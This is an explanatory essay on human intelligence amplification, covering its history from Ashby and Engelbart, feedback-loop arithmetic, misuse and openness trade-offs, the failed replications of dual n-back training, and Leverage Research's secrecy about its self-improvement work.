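# Intelligence amplification research and the worry about who would control its results

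## What intelligence amplification research aims at and why control of it matters

Intelligence amplification (IA) is any method that makes people better at solving problems where thinking is the bottleneck. Examples include training, drugs, changes to the genome, brain electrodes and software. Some researchers call it cognitive enhancement, and others call it human intelligence amplification (HIA). Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers instead try to build a machine that does the thinking itself. The two overlap because a person with a good enough machine can solve problems they couldn't solve alone, and most readers today would call the first "intelligence-amplifier" described on paper AI.

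Much of the recent writing on IA comes from the rationalist community, a movement that formed around the website LessWrong in the late 2000s. Its members try to reason better, and many of them think that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Some of them wanted IA but also came to fear it, because a method that made people far better at thinking would make them better at most tasks that require thought, including developing weapons and persuading people, and so would give power to whoever controlled it. Leverage Research, a group close to the community, kept much of its work on self-improvement secret for years.

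### Weak gains and strong gains

Whether the fear is reasonable depends a good deal on the size of the gain, which is usually measured in IQ points. Test designers set the average score at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average, at 15. If scores follow a bell curve, about one person in 44 scores above 130 and one in 740 above 145.

A weak gain is a few IQ points. An average person who gains five points moves from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd, a welcome change that colleagues might never notice. A strong gain is roughly 30 to 50 points. With 50 extra points, the same person would score 150, as about one person in 2,300 does.

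Weak gains add up when many people get them. If a whole country gained five IQ points and the distribution of scores kept its shape, the share of people above 145 would nearly triple. But a weak gain doesn't give anyone an ability that millions of others lack, so it is not much use to a would-be tyrant. The worry about control is about strong gains, or weak gains that lead to strong ones.

### Where the idea came from

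Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, started from a shortage. The author, a British psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and animals), thought that people had built a civilisation they no longer understood. Finding a genius to run it would not help much, because tests turned up few people with IQs over 150 and nobody over 200. The Romans had faced the same limit with muscle. They could have bred stronger slaves, but the real advance came when engineers tapped power outside the body. A modern workman has a thousand horsepower at hand and supplies about a tenth of one himself. An amplifier with that ratio, Ashby wrote, would give a brain-worker an IQ of a million. (IQ points do not multiply the way horsepower does, so the figure is best taken as a flourish.)

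Ashby proposed a mechanism that treats problem-solving as selection. Any random process will eventually produce correct answers along with a vast number of wrong ones, and the hard part is picking out the right one. Ashby split this selection into two stages. For example, someone who knows two plumbers makes a one-bit choice between them, and a secretary then finds the chosen plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory, which is a 15.6-bit selection. The small choice leads to a much larger one, just as a designer could build a machine that searches far more possibilities than the designer ever considered.

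The human's remaining task is to choose the criterion. Krippendorff's summary of the scheme in *Intelligence Amplification* says that the intelligence the machine amplifies comes from the choice of criterion and the building of the machine. Ashby's own example was a society with fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and a minimum family income of £500 a year. Those are decent aims, but the machine would search just as effectively for a user with worse ones. The question of who controls the amplifier therefore applied to the first design, though Ashby wrote simply of what "we" want.

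In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist Licklider (1960) proposed that people should set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results while computers did the clerical work. He had logged his own working hours in 1957 and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by looking things up, calculating and plotting graphs. He conceded that machines alone would probably dominate thinking in the distant future, and argued only for a long interim in which people and computers together would make the main advances. He thought this interim might last 10 years or 500.

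The engineer Douglas Engelbart turned these ideas into a research programme at the Stanford Research Institute. His *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) defined the aim as increasing a person's capability to approach, understand and solve complex problems. He treated a trained human, together with artifacts, language and methods, as one system, and expected gains from redesigning it. He accepted the label "intelligence amplification" but said he was not trying to raise native intelligence.

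He also proposed augmenting computer programmers first, for nine practical reasons. For instance, programmers can work alone, and a program either runs or fails, so researchers can measure whether the augmentation helps. The ninth reason, the important one here, is that an augmentation laboratory writes programs itself, so better programming tools would speed up the making of better tools. Engelbart called this the "basic regenerative feature" of the plan and designed the plan to exploit it.

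Six years later the laboratory was running that way. Engelbart and English (1968), in *A Research Center for Augmenting Human Intellect*, described a "bootstrap" group that developed tools to improve its own work. The researchers were their own experimental subjects, writing their plans, programs and reports on the system they were building and pointing at the screen with a device they called the mouse.

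On 9 December 1968, Engelbart demonstrated the system to a large conference audience in San Francisco. DARPA's *Mother of All Demos* credits the US defence research agency ARPA and the Air Force with funding it, so the military had funded an intelligence amplifier that its makers then showed publicly on a 22-foot screen. The Doug Engelbart Institute describes 90 minutes of live work before a full hall, with the computer 30 miles away. This openness immediately attracted at least one volunteer. In *Doug Engelbart Introduction*, Irby recalled that he went in with no idea what to expect, then cornered Engelbart's colleague Bill English afterwards and offered to help. English told him they were looking for people.

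### The routes now under discussion

Engelbart's successors in the rationalist community want the very thing he disclaimed. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), by tsvibt, a LessWrong user who works on human intelligence amplification, goes through the candidate methods one at a time. The goal is to produce many people seven standard deviations above the mean. That is an IQ of 205, or one person in a trillion, so probably nobody now alive qualifies. No test can measure such a score, so the number only describes how rare these people would be. The author wants such people because of a belief that no one alive can work out how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do the whole range of human intellectual work, without disaster.

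| Route | What researchers would do | Main obstacles, according to tsvibt |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teach better habits of thought, as mathematicians learned to demand proof | Nobody can observe thinking directly, so people struggle to share, test or repair a technique |
| Drugs | Give nootropics, or signalling molecules that might reopen childhood learning | Nootropics are too weak; signalling molecules may have unknown side effects, and some learning windows may have closed for good |
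| Stimulation | Apply magnetic fields or ultrasound to the brain | May remove inhibitions, but probably leaves a person's best thinking where it was |
| Implants | Wire distant brain areas together, or connect two brains | Current devices make fewer than 10,000 connections where a major effect within one brain probably needs over a million, and electrodes kill neurons |
| Genetics | Edit the brain cells of adults, or choose the genome of a future child | Adult editing tops out at 2 or 3 standard deviations on an optimistic view; a child takes a long time to grow up |
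| Brain emulation | Scan a brain, simulate it, then improve the simulation | Scientists know little about the slower processes in neurons, and partial success could itself speed up AGI |
| Software | Move parts of thinking to outside tools such as search engines | The tools depend heavily on context, and human thought remains the core of the work |

In tsvibt's view, most of the familiar candidates, including brain training, nootropics, good sleep and memory systems, are "weaksauce". For language models, tsvibt's answer is a flat "no", but that verdict deserves less weight than the others because the models have improved a great deal since 2024.

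Pessimism about simple fixes rests on an argument that tsvibt calls Algernon's law. If evolution could have made a change to the human brain and did not, the change probably brings no net benefit to reproduction. A simple tweak that made people much cleverer without drawbacks ought to be in the population already. There are ways around the law, because people today can spare the extra calories that a hungrier brain would burn, have metal and radio, which evolution lacked, and may be willing to trade some fertility for intelligence. But the law gives a reason to expect small gains from pills, and larger ones only from methods that make changes evolution could not produce or would not have favored.

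tsvibt favours choosing the genome of a future child, which the overview estimates would add more than 3.3 standard deviations, or about 50 IQ points. That would bring an otherwise average child to about 150, well short of 205.

The overview opens with a table that compares the methods in numbers, which its author repeatedly says are made up. That is more candid than most forecasts, but it means the table's ranking of the methods is the judgement of one well-informed advocate. The overview's account of the obstacles is easier to check than the ranking, and more useful.

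### The feedback loop

A feedback loop exists when researchers use the capability they gained from a method to improve that method further. This loop, which is Engelbart's regenerative feature, could turn a modest discovery into a frightening one. Simple algebra shows when that could happen.

Suppose a team achieves one unit of improvement, and that this unit lets the team find k further units that it would otherwise have missed. Those k units lead to k × k more, and so on. The total is

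1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k), for k below 1.

If the total is T, the terms after the first add up to kT, so T = 1 + kT. Solving for T gives the formula. A team that starts with 1 unit ends up with 2 if k = 0.5 and 10 if k = 0.9. If k is 1 or more, each round adds at least as much as the one before, so the total grows without limit.

The total is very sensitive to k when k is close to 1. Raising k from 0.5 to 0.55 moves the total from 2 to about 2.2, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 moves the total from 10 to 20. Nobody has measured k for any method in the table above, let alone to two decimal places.

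In this model, the value of a head start also depends on k. If two teams use the same method and one is a single round ahead, the gap between them after n further rounds is kⁿ. After ten rounds, the gap is almost zero if k = 0.5, but about six times its original size if k = 1.2, and the team behind will never catch up by running the same loop. The fear that the first team will dominate everyone else is therefore justified only if k is above 1 or the leader keeps the method secret. For any k, a secret method gives its owner the full 1/(1 − k) while everyone else gets nothing.

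All of this assumes that k stays constant, and there are good reasons to doubt it. Researchers find the easy improvements first. Engelbart recommended going for the quickest gains and using them to pursue the next, which leaves the slower ones for later. If k starts at 1.5 and halves every round, the total comes to about 4.1 units, whereas the simple model with a constant k of 1.5 predicts an explosion. Engelbart partly answers this doubt. He expected each improvement to trigger a chain of others across dozens of disciplines, and progress to continue until every one of those disciplines had come to a standstill. This supports a long series of improvements more strongly than it supports a k that never falls.

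The model also leaves out time. With k = 0.9, a team needs 22 rounds, counting the first, to collect nine-tenths of the total. That takes under two years if a round is a month of training, but more than four centuries if a round is a child growing up. In the discussion under *HIA and X-risk part 2*, a post that tsvibt published in January 2026, one participant suggests that implants or signalling molecules could in theory arrive much faster than other methods. Implants and signalling molecules would presumably have shorter rounds as well. The model also assumes that thinking is what holds the research back, but a cleverer surgeon still has to wait for the patient to heal.

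The one laboratory that deliberately built itself around the loop offers a little evidence. Its researchers used their own tools for years and produced remarkable things, but they did not pull far ahead of everyone else. According to DARPA, the system's time-sharing technology became impractical once the new ARPA network spread its users out, and its influence came through the technologies it led to. That looks like a k well below 1. But this is a single case, and the laboratory used 1960s computers and did not try to change the brain.

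### Misuse by the few, misuse by the many, and honest mistakes

If a strong method of intelligence amplification exists, one danger is misuse by the few, in which a small group that alone controls the method uses it to do harm. Such a group could out-plan its rivals and regulators, and outsiders might not know what it was capable of. The natural remedy is to spread the method, so that rivals who also have it can resist the group and critics who understand it can check the group's claims.

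Misuse by the many happens when a method spreads and some of its users are malicious or reckless. The risk grows with the number of users. If each user has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster that no one else can stop, the chance of at least one disaster is 0.1 per cent with ten users and 63 per cent with ten thousand. The natural remedy is to restrict the method to a few careful people, but this gives a small group sole control of it.

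That sum assumes that users act independently and that the other 9,999 enhanced users can do nothing to prevent the harm. How plausible this is depends on the harm. Someone who wants to rule a country needs other people to be weaker, so giving them the same method is a defence, but someone who wants to release a pathogen needs only the ability to make it. People who fear domination will therefore lean towards openness, and people who fear weapons towards restriction, even if they agree on all the facts about the method.

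Enhanced people could also do great damage while meaning well. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, tsvibt (2025) describes having always assumed that more brainpower is good for humanity, until several people asked whether human intelligence amplification (HIA) would produce more smart people who then build AGI with the wrong goals. That would create an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Neither openness nor restriction would clearly prevent this kind of misjudgement. Openness lets outsiders catch an error if they don't share it, while restriction reduces both the number of people who can make the error and the number who might notice it.

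Researchers who experiment on themselves, as the Stanford group did, also judge their own improvement, and may misjudge it. Engelbart's choice of programming was a partial safeguard, because programmers can clearly tell whether a program works. A group that trains itself in philosophy or political strategy has no test as clear, and could become more confident without becoming more capable.

### Publishing a method and giving access to it

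"Openness" can mean open publication or general access, and people often confuse the two. Open publication means releasing the knowledge of how a method works. General access means that anyone who wants the method can use it, whether or not its makers have published how it works.

Engelbart and English published the design of the Stanford laboratory's system, down to the wheels under the mouse, but wrote that the system was not meant for a general community of users. Ten of its twelve consoles normally stood in the offices of the research staff. A company that sells a drug or a program but keeps the formula or code secret does the reverse.

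Publishing a method and giving people access to it address different dangers. Publication protects better against misuse by a small group, because others with enough money and skill can rebuild the method and examine it. With access alone, the supplier stays in control and can raise the price, cut off a customer or withhold a better version, even with ten million users.

Preventing misuse by large numbers of people means restricting access, and whether that can be done without also restricting publication depends on the method of amplification. Implants and gene editing need clinics, equipment and trained staff, so a government could license the clinics while the science stayed public. For a training technique, anyone who can read the manual has most of the access they need. An emulated brain is a file, and once the file is in circulation, the only significant cost of another copy is the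 computer to run it.

Publication is also much harder to reverse. A supplier can close a clinic or switch off a server, but nobody can withdraw a published method from the people who have read it. A careful group that does not know its k, or does not know who would use its method, therefore has an honest reason to begin with limited access and publish later. A group that only wants to keep the advantage can give the same reason, and outsiders who cannot see the method will find it hard to tell the two apart.

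## Leverage Research's 2011 survey of methods, and what later experiments found

Leverage Research began its work on intelligence amplification with a literature review of what others had already tried. Joe Corabi led the review from May to August 2011, with help from Justin Shovelain and Leverage's founder, Geoff Anders. Anders published the results ten years later in *Intelligence Amplification Map* (2021) and attached Corabi's original paper.

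The attraction was a possible feedback loop. Anders wanted to know how effective it would be, how hard it would be to start, and "whether the resulting researchers would act in ways that benefited humanity". Corabi had raised the last point near the end of his 2011 paper. He assumed that both good and bad people can be clever, and that a person can become more benevolent without any change in intelligence. Anyone who enhanced people for good ends would therefore have to work on those people's motives separately, but he did not suggest how.

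### Forty-six methods, four of them promising

Corabi rated 46 methods from 1 to 5 on the size of the effect, the importance of that kind of effect, the probability that the method works, and the cost. He put a question mark in the table where he couldn't judge. In his paper he sorted the known methods into nine groups: cognitive training, heuristics, creativity training, meditation, biofeedback, drugs, nutrition, exercise, and physical stimulation of the brain. None of the groups covers genes or implants.

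Only four methods seemed likely to have notable effects, all of them ways of memorising things. Someone who uses the method of loci memorises a familiar route, turns each item into a vivid picture and imagines the pictures at successive stops along the route. The peg method replaces the route with a numbered list of about 20 objects, and the chaining method links each picture directly to the next, as in a story. Chunking means breaking a long string into short groups, as most people do with phone numbers.

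These methods do work. Corabi mentioned a memory champion, Clemens Mayer, who used the method of loci to memorise 1,040 random digits in half an hour. But he acknowledged that a list in a memory palace is hardly better than a list on paper, because the information doesn't "sink in", and people struggle to draw inferences from it until they have rehearsed it a good deal. The four methods, some of them thousands of years old, were the best results of a search for ways to raise intelligence, but Corabi classed them all as heuristics, which help people use the abilities they have without improving them.

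Anders called the assessments shallow, noted that the team had mostly not tested the methods, and was not very confident in the results. He also published his negative verdict on everything except mnemonics in 2021, after a decade of disappointing experiments, and Corabi's 2011 paper is more optimistic. Corabi saw "some reason for general optimism" about intensive training and considered meditation one of the most promising indirect methods. Leverage then chose cognitive training for its next, deeper study, so the later evidence on training is the fairest test of where the survey led.

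### The dual n-back task

The training method that attracted the most attention in 2011 was a computer exercise called dual n-back. A voice reads a letter every three seconds while a square lights up in one of eight positions on the screen. The player presses one key if the square is where it was n steps earlier, and another if the letter matches the one from n steps earlier. Suppose n is 2 and the letters are K, T, K, R, T. The player should press the letter key at the second K but not at the second T, which comes three steps after the first. The program raises n when the player does well and lowers it when they do badly, so the task stays hard.

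The exercise trains working memory, which holds and manipulates information during a task. Psychologists hoped it would also raise fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems without relying on prior knowledge. The hope was reasonable because people with better working memory tend to score higher on tests of fluid intelligence, and the two share about half their variation.

Jaeggi, Buschkuehl and colleagues (2008), in *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory*, reported that training working memory improved young adults' reasoning. Four groups practised for 8, 12, 17 or 19 days, about 25 minutes a day, and each had an untrained comparison group. Before and after, everyone took a reasoning test that involved finding the missing piece of an abstract pattern. The trained groups improved more than the others, and the training explained 7 per cent of the variation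 in scores, according to the summary in *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity*. More days of practice also seemed to bring larger gains.

This was a startling claim, because many psychologists thought that adults' fluid intelligence barely changes. If it was right, an amplification programme could use a computer game to make its own researchers better at reasoning within three weeks. Corabi wrote that the question was still unsettled, and he cited a criticism that Jaeggi's team had timed the reasoning tests in an unorthodox way that might have made them invalid.

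The caution was justified. In *No evidence of intelligence improvement after working memory training*, Redick, Shipstead and colleagues examined the four separate studies behind the combined result and found that they were hardly comparable. The 8-day groups took a different reasoning test from the rest. The 19-day groups had 20 minutes for the test, while the 12-day and 17-day groups had 10. Two of the four studies showed a benefit and the other two did not.

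The groups were also tiny, with 7 to 11 people in each. If a researcher draws two groups of eight at random from the same population, the gap between their average scores has a standard error of half a standard deviation, or 7.5 IQ points. Comparing people with their own earlier scores removes some of this noise, but a study this small can still easily produce an impressive gain by luck.

### Transfer, and why the comparison group matters

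Practice nearly always makes people better at what they practise, but intelligence amplification requires the improvement to carry over to other tasks. Psychologists call this transfer. Near transfer is improvement on a similar task, such as a different memory test. Far transfer is improvement on a task quite unlike the training, such as a reasoning test after weeks of memory practice, and only this would count as a gain in general intelligence.

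Corabi had noticed one reason far transfer might fail. He pointed out that players can use chunking to remember grid positions in dual n-back. For instance, they might see a group of lit squares as a familiar shape. This improves their scores but doesn't help them solve a new problem in physics.

Measuring far transfer is harder than it looks, because people's scores rise for reasons unrelated to the training. They do better the second time they take a test, simply because they have seen that kind of test before. People who have given up twenty afternoons to a training programme may also expect to improve, and so try harder. Call the first gain r, the second e, and the true effect of the training t. Then:

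- a trained person gains r + e + t;
- a person in a passive control group, who does nothing between the tests, gains r;
- a person in an active control group, who practises some other demanding task, gains r + e.

A researcher who subtracts the passive group's gain from the trained group's gain is left with the effect of the participants' enthusiasm (e) plus the effect of the training (t), and will attribute both to the training. Subtracting the active group's gain leaves only t, provided that the active group's task is equally engaging and doesn't itself improve the ability being tested. Jaeggi and colleagues had compared their trainees with passive groups.

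### The attempts to repeat the result

Redick and colleagues designed their own trial to avoid these problems. One group did 20 sessions of dual n-back. An active control group did 20 sessions of visual search, looking for a letter F among Es and Ts on a screen that grew more crowded as they improved. The team chose visual search because earlier work with more than 500 people had found no link between it and working memory. A third group did no training. The experimenters didn't tell anyone to expect to improve.

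The team also used 17 different tests, eight of them of fluid intelligence, because someone can get better at a single test without getting better at reasoning. They gave the tests before, halfway through and after the training to see whether any gain grew with practice. They analysed results from 73 people. Both trained groups got better at the tasks they practised, but the training did not improve their scores on any of the 17 tests.

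*Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence* (Thompson, Waskom and colleagues, 2013) describes a similar trial with 58 young adults. The trainees did 20 sessions of about 40 minutes, more training than anyone received in the 2008 study, and the active control group practised tracking several moving objects at once. These are some of the average scores before and after.

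| Test | Dual n-back group | Object-tracking group | Untrained group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual n-back (accuracy index) | 1.09 → 2.60 | 1.14 → 1.38 | 1.15 → 1.41 |
| Object tracking (speed) | 6.28 → 7.19 | 6.76 → 14.3 | 6.13 → 6.36 |
| Remembering items while checking sums | 47.4 → 58.5 | 47.0 → 51.7 | 51.6 → 60.1 |
| Pattern reasoning (out of 17) | 13.3 → 13.2 | 13.6 → 13.3 | 13.3 → 12.7 |

The dual n-back group more than doubled its score on the trained task, and the participants retested six months later had kept the skill, but the group's reasoning scores didn't move. The third row shows why a comparison group matters. The trainees gained 11 points on a memory test they had not practised, but people who had no training gained 8.5. On a second pattern-reasoning test, not shown in the table, the dual n-back group improved less than the other two groups.

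Neither trial was large, so each could have missed a small benefit. The trained groups did not improve more than the untrained groups, as they would have if the active control task had also raised intelligence and so hidden the effect of dual n-back.

Other researchers tried different ages and programmes and got similar results. Lawlor-Savage and Goghari (*Dual N-Back Working Memory Training in Healthy Adults*, 2016) gave people aged 30 to 60 five weeks of training and found no improvement in reasoning, processing speed or even working memory. Clark, Lawlor-Savage and Goghari (*Working memory training in healthy young adults*, 2017) compared a six-week programme with both kinds of control group, and the results again favoured no effect. Rode, Robson and colleagues (*Is Working Memory Training Effective?*, 2014) compared 156 schoolchildren who did memory training with 126 who stayed in ordinary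 lessons. That comparison should have favoured the training, but the transfer was very small and inconsistent.

The evidence for near transfer is somewhat better. In *Working Memory Training May Increase Working Memory Capacity but Not Fluid Intelligence*, Harrison, Shipstead and colleagues found that people who practised complex memory tasks got better at similar tasks with new materials, but their fluid intelligence did not change.

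### The pooled results

A LessWrong user complained that one failed replication doesn't settle much, commenting under a post with the same title as Redick's paper, *No evidence of intelligence improvement after working memory training*. The user listed several other studies that readers ought to weigh. The 2014 review *Working Memory Training in Schizophrenia and Healthy Populations* still supported the hopeful view, based on multiple studies in healthy people. Researchers usually address such disagreement with a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many trials.

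Sala and Gobet (2019), in *Cognitive Training Does Not Enhance General Cognition*, reviewed the meta-analyses of working-memory training, including their own. Training improved performance on memory tasks but had no appreciable effect on intelligence. One earlier meta-analysis had found a small but significant benefit from n-back training. A reanalysis of the same data found a benefit close to zero in the trials with active control groups, as one would expect if the original gain came mostly from participants' expectations.

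Sala and Gobet call an effect "near-zero" if it is smaller than 0.05 standard deviations, which is three-quarters of a point on an IQ scale. The top of the range they call "small", 0.20, is only three points.

They found a similar pattern with video games, music and chess. Good chess players and musicians score higher than other people on general cognitive tests. But in one study, twins with musical training had the same IQ as their untrained co-twins, so the more likely explanation is that clever people take up these activities and stick with them. Chess lessons seem to help in the usual kind of trial, but Sala and Gobet knew of only four studies that compared chess with another activity, and none found a significant effect.

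Sala and Gobet are committed critics of the field, and they reached some of these conclusions by rejecting other people's statistical methods. The overall pattern of smaller effects in better-designed trials deserves more weight than any single estimate. In a later paper, *Cognitive training*, Gobet and Sala concluded that the average far transfer is nil and that the types of training hardly differ, which would mean that none of them produces far transfer.

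Longer practice doesn't seem to raise intelligence either. The *'DNB' directory*, a bibliography on the writer Gwern's website, includes a 2021 paper by Watrin and colleagues, *Training Working Memory for 2 Years—No Evidence of Latent Transfer to Intelligence*. But all of these studies concern practice at set tasks, games and hobbies, and they leave the effect of teaching people better ways to reason largely untested.

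### Drugs and electrical stimulation

The evidence on stimulants in Corabi's 2011 paper is thin. The paper cites a talk in a neurobiology class for its most striking claim, that the attention-disorder drug Ritalin raised ordinary students' average scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test, by 100 points.

Several of the better-documented results involve people with some deficit, such as a lack of sleep. In one study, the Alzheimer's drug donepezil improved memory in people who had missed a night's sleep but not in people who had slept, although another small study found benefits in healthy volunteers. Modafinil, which keeps people with narcolepsy awake, improved memory for digits but less clearly helped with planning, and it may help people with lower IQs more. Creatine improved the test scores of vegetarians, who get little of it from food.

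A drug that restores a tired person to normal is useful, but it doesn't take anyone far beyond their best, and a larger dose of a stimulant eventually does harm. These studies are old and mostly small, so conclusions about drugs have to be more tentative than those about training. Corabi had found no drug with a large, well-established effect on healthy, rested people.

Corabi found hardly any research on electrical stimulation. The best-known version sends a weak current through electrodes on the scalp. Sala and Gobet cite a meta-analysis in which adding this current to working-memory training did little to improve memory or intelligence. That is a weak test of stimulation itself, because the training it was supposed to boost doesn't work.

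### Whether to aim at weak methods first

In 2026, tsvibt argued against starting with weak methods, which tsvibt defines as those that add less than one standard deviation, or 15 IQ points, while strong methods add more than 2.5, or about 38 points. The case for starting with weak methods is that a gain of a few points ought to be easier to achieve than a gain of 40, and researchers could use it on themselves straight away.

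Part of the case is that intelligence brings increasing returns, so that someone whose IQ rises from 130 to 160 contributes more than someone who goes from 100 to 130. This favours strong methods, as tsvibt's arithmetic shows. People above 160 become about 1.6 times as common if a tenth of a population gains half a standard deviation, but about 50 times as common if only a hundredth gains three standard deviations.

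Per user, then, the strong method produces nearly 800 times as many extra people above 160. But this ratio depends heavily on the threshold, and is only about 19 for people above 130. The argument is powerful if progress depends on a few exceptional minds, but much weaker if it depends on many able ones, and tsvibt offers no evidence about which is true.

The other main reason is that weak methods may not be much easier to find than strong ones. On this view, the hard part is learning what raises general intelligence at all, and anyone who has learned that can probably push the method further. The history of dual n-back fits this well, because researchers found no general gain, rather than a small one they couldn't enlarge.

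Still, the argument is partly circular, as tsvibt more or less admits, because tsvibt counts a plan as weak if its backers have no good reason to expect a general effect, and such plans tend to fail. There are also real gains that nobody knows how to enlarge. Taking lead out of drinking water protects children's intelligence, but a city can only do it once. Schooling raises IQ scores too, although it is unclear how large, lasting and general the gains are, and another 30 years of lessons would probably not add 40 points.

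tsvibt also considers whether weak gains could speed up the search for strong ones. In a team of five, one person could stop working on strong methods and instead persuade the other four to take piracetam, a supposed memory drug. That person would have to raise the others' output by a quarter to make up for the lost work. No method in the trials above produced a gain close to that. In a team of 16 the figure is about 7 per cent, and tsvibt thinks the experiment might be worthwhile at roughly that size. tsvibt also allows that several weak methods might add up if they act on the brain in different ways, and would like someone to make a determined and well-documented attempt to find out.

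### How much power a weak method gives

This evidence greatly weakens the worry about misuse for the methods in Corabi's survey. Dual n-back training makes people better at dual n-back and little else, so keeping it secret in 2008 would have given no one much of an advantage. Mnemonics are more useful, but anyone can look them up, and a notebook does much the same job.

Even a real IQ gain of half a standard deviation would do little for a small group. Among 1,000 people chosen at random, it would raise the expected number with an IQ above 160 from 0.03 to about 0.2, while a gain of three standard deviations would raise it to about 160 people. A group that wanted clever members would do better to recruit them than to use a method that produced only the smaller gain.

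A weak method can still mislead the people who use it. Thompson and colleagues' trainees more than doubled their scores on the task they practised, and a closed group that judged itself by such scores would have thought it had succeeded. Because Jaeggi and colleagues had published their method, other laboratories could try to repeat the result, and they found that the method was weak.

The failure of brain games in these trials is no evidence about whether embryo selection or gene editing would work. Those methods would act through the genome before the brain forms, whereas the trials tested whether practice can change the abilities of people whose brains have already largely developed.

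## Leverage Research's secrecy about human self-improvement, 2012 to 2019

In April 2012, eight months after Corabi finished his survey, Leverage Research decided to do part of its research in secret. The survey had found nothing stronger than memory tricks, but some of Leverage's researchers hoped that a better understanding of psychology would let them improve themselves repeatedly. The group worried about who might misuse the results if they succeeded. Some form of secrecy lasted until the project ended in June 2019.

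The fullest account of the decision is a draft history and FAQ by Leverage Research (2023), which staff wrote partly from memory. They did so years after the decision, and after former members had publicly criticised the project, so their statements about the group's motives should be read with some caution. The figures and claims of success are also Leverage's own.

### How the project grew

Anders started the project in January 2011. He hired ambitious people, brought them together in one place and let them choose what to work on. Leverage estimates that the group had 45 members at its peak and put in about 140 person-years of work over eight and a half years, an average of about 16 people at a time. The non-profit part cost $3.8 million. The total cost was higher because the collaboration also included for-profit companies that funded themselves.

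In early 2011 and again in early 2012, some of the researchers proposed what Leverage calls the human self-improvement cycle. They would learn how people think, use that knowledge to become better thinkers, and so get better at learning how people think. This is Engelbart's feedback loop with psychology in place of software. Leverage now describes the early project as, among other things, a "stealth attempt" to start this cycle.

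For the first three years, Leverage's researchers considered almost any approach. They ruled out work on artificial general intelligence as too risky, and drugs for raising intelligence as too unlikely to work soon. They also dropped brain-based methods, and decided that sleep research would be too hard for the likely reward. By June 2014 they had settled on training informed by psychology, and they turned down a $10 million venture fund to concentrate on it. They spent most of another year checking their ideas, then made psychology their main subject for the rest of the project.

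### The training

The training drew on Connection Theory, an account of human belief and action that Anders had developed in 2008. Leverage used it to predict what would change a person's beliefs or behaviour. In Belief Reporting, which Leverage developed in 2014, people use introspection to test whether they believe a statement or its negation. Charting arranges these reports in a diagram of boxes and arrows, which often shows how a person's beliefs connect to their goals.

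Suppose a researcher keeps putting off writing. They might report believing that their colleagues would lose respect for them if they wrote a bad draft. The chart would connect that belief to the wish for respect and to the delay, and a trainer could then try to change the belief. If the researcher studied how to train people and now wrote more about it, the next trainee would benefit.

From 2015, Leverage focused on topics that would help it train people to design better training. It says it developed hundreds of models, techniques and practices, and that many of them made people better at improving further. It also says that people who tried the training appeared to improve, and that the feedback loops it expected seemed to be happening.

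Leverage mentions no comparison group, so the members' own expectations could explain the improvement, as with the early results on dual n-back. A strong loop that ran for four years should also have been easy to notice, but Leverage reports no measurement of one.

### The stated reasons for secrecy

Leverage says that it wanted to prevent misuse of its research and to protect people's privacy. It feared misuse mainly because nobody at Leverage knew how hard it would be to start a self-improvement loop in people, or how powerful the loop would become. They also didn't know whether there were "strategic actors" who would use new technologies to do harm, and Leverage doesn't name any. The method might not have worked, and there might have been nobody who wanted to abuse it, but in 2012 it would have been just as hard to show either of those things as to show the opposite.

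The case for privacy was simpler, since a chart can record things a person has told nobody else. That is a good reason to keep individual charts confidential, as a therapist does with notes, but not to withhold the method.

In November 2019 Larissa Hesketh-Rowe, who had recently joined Leverage and was handling its communications, wrote that some research had seemed dangerous to share, but that often the researchers just lacked the time. They wanted to move quickly through many subjects, and explaining unusual methods to outsiders takes a long time. Outsiders couldn't tell whether Leverage was withholding a dangerous result, hadn't written up a result, or had no result at all.

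In a comment on her article, a reader posting as casebash granted that greater knowledge of psychology would be powerful, but asked why it should be expected to do good rather than improve propaganda and marketing. Hesketh-Rowe answered that it could help with depression, improve relationships and help people think more clearly, and that Leverage's work had mostly aimed at benefits like these. She agreed that researchers should think through the downsides in advance.

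casebash's question points to a danger that doesn't depend on a feedback loop. Self-improvement makes the user more capable, whereas propaganda works on other people, and it doesn't have to work very well. A technique that changed the mind of one extra listener in a hundred would win over 10,000 people in an audience of a million. A psychological method could therefore be dangerous even if its effect was weak, while a gain of a few IQ points gives its owner very little power. This seems a better argument for caution about psychology than the one about runaway self-improvement. It applies only loosely to Leverage's own techniques, though, because they needed a cooperative subject who was willing to look inward. They would be more use to someone who wanted to influence a trusting colleague than to someone who wanted to sway a country.

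How other rationalists saw the danger at the time is harder to establish. In October 2021, Anders discussed Leverage's history with Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning. In a chat log published with the *Transcript for Geoff Anders and Anna Salamon's Oct 23* conversation, participants recalled a heated argument between the two in 2014 about dualism, the view that the mind is separate from the body. One participant, who signed as habrykas, wrote that the argument had given him nightmares and was a big part of why he distanced himself from Leverage. This is one person's memory from seven years later, but he was frightened by the people and didn't mention any fear that their methods would work too well.

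### What members could publish and teach

Leverage wanted its researchers to talk freely with one another without outsiders learning much of what they said. From 2012 to 2016, members needed permission to post any long piece of writing online. A team reviewed the requests and, according to Leverage, approved most of them. In 2016 Leverage gave members general permission to post long pieces unrelated to their work there.

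*Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0*, an anonymous post from September 2021, described stricter rules. It said that Leverage asked people to sign an agreement barring them from publishing almost anything, and that someone who started a personal blog on unrelated subjects without permission was sternly reprimanded. Leverage answered that, as far as Anders could remember, it had never refused permission to publish ordinary personal material. Both statements could be true, because people who expect a reprimand may not ask for permission.

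Leverage also tried to share information with outsiders in ways that made it unlikely to spread. It admits that this made its communication extremely confusing, especially to the communities it recruited from, and that the effects still cause controversy.

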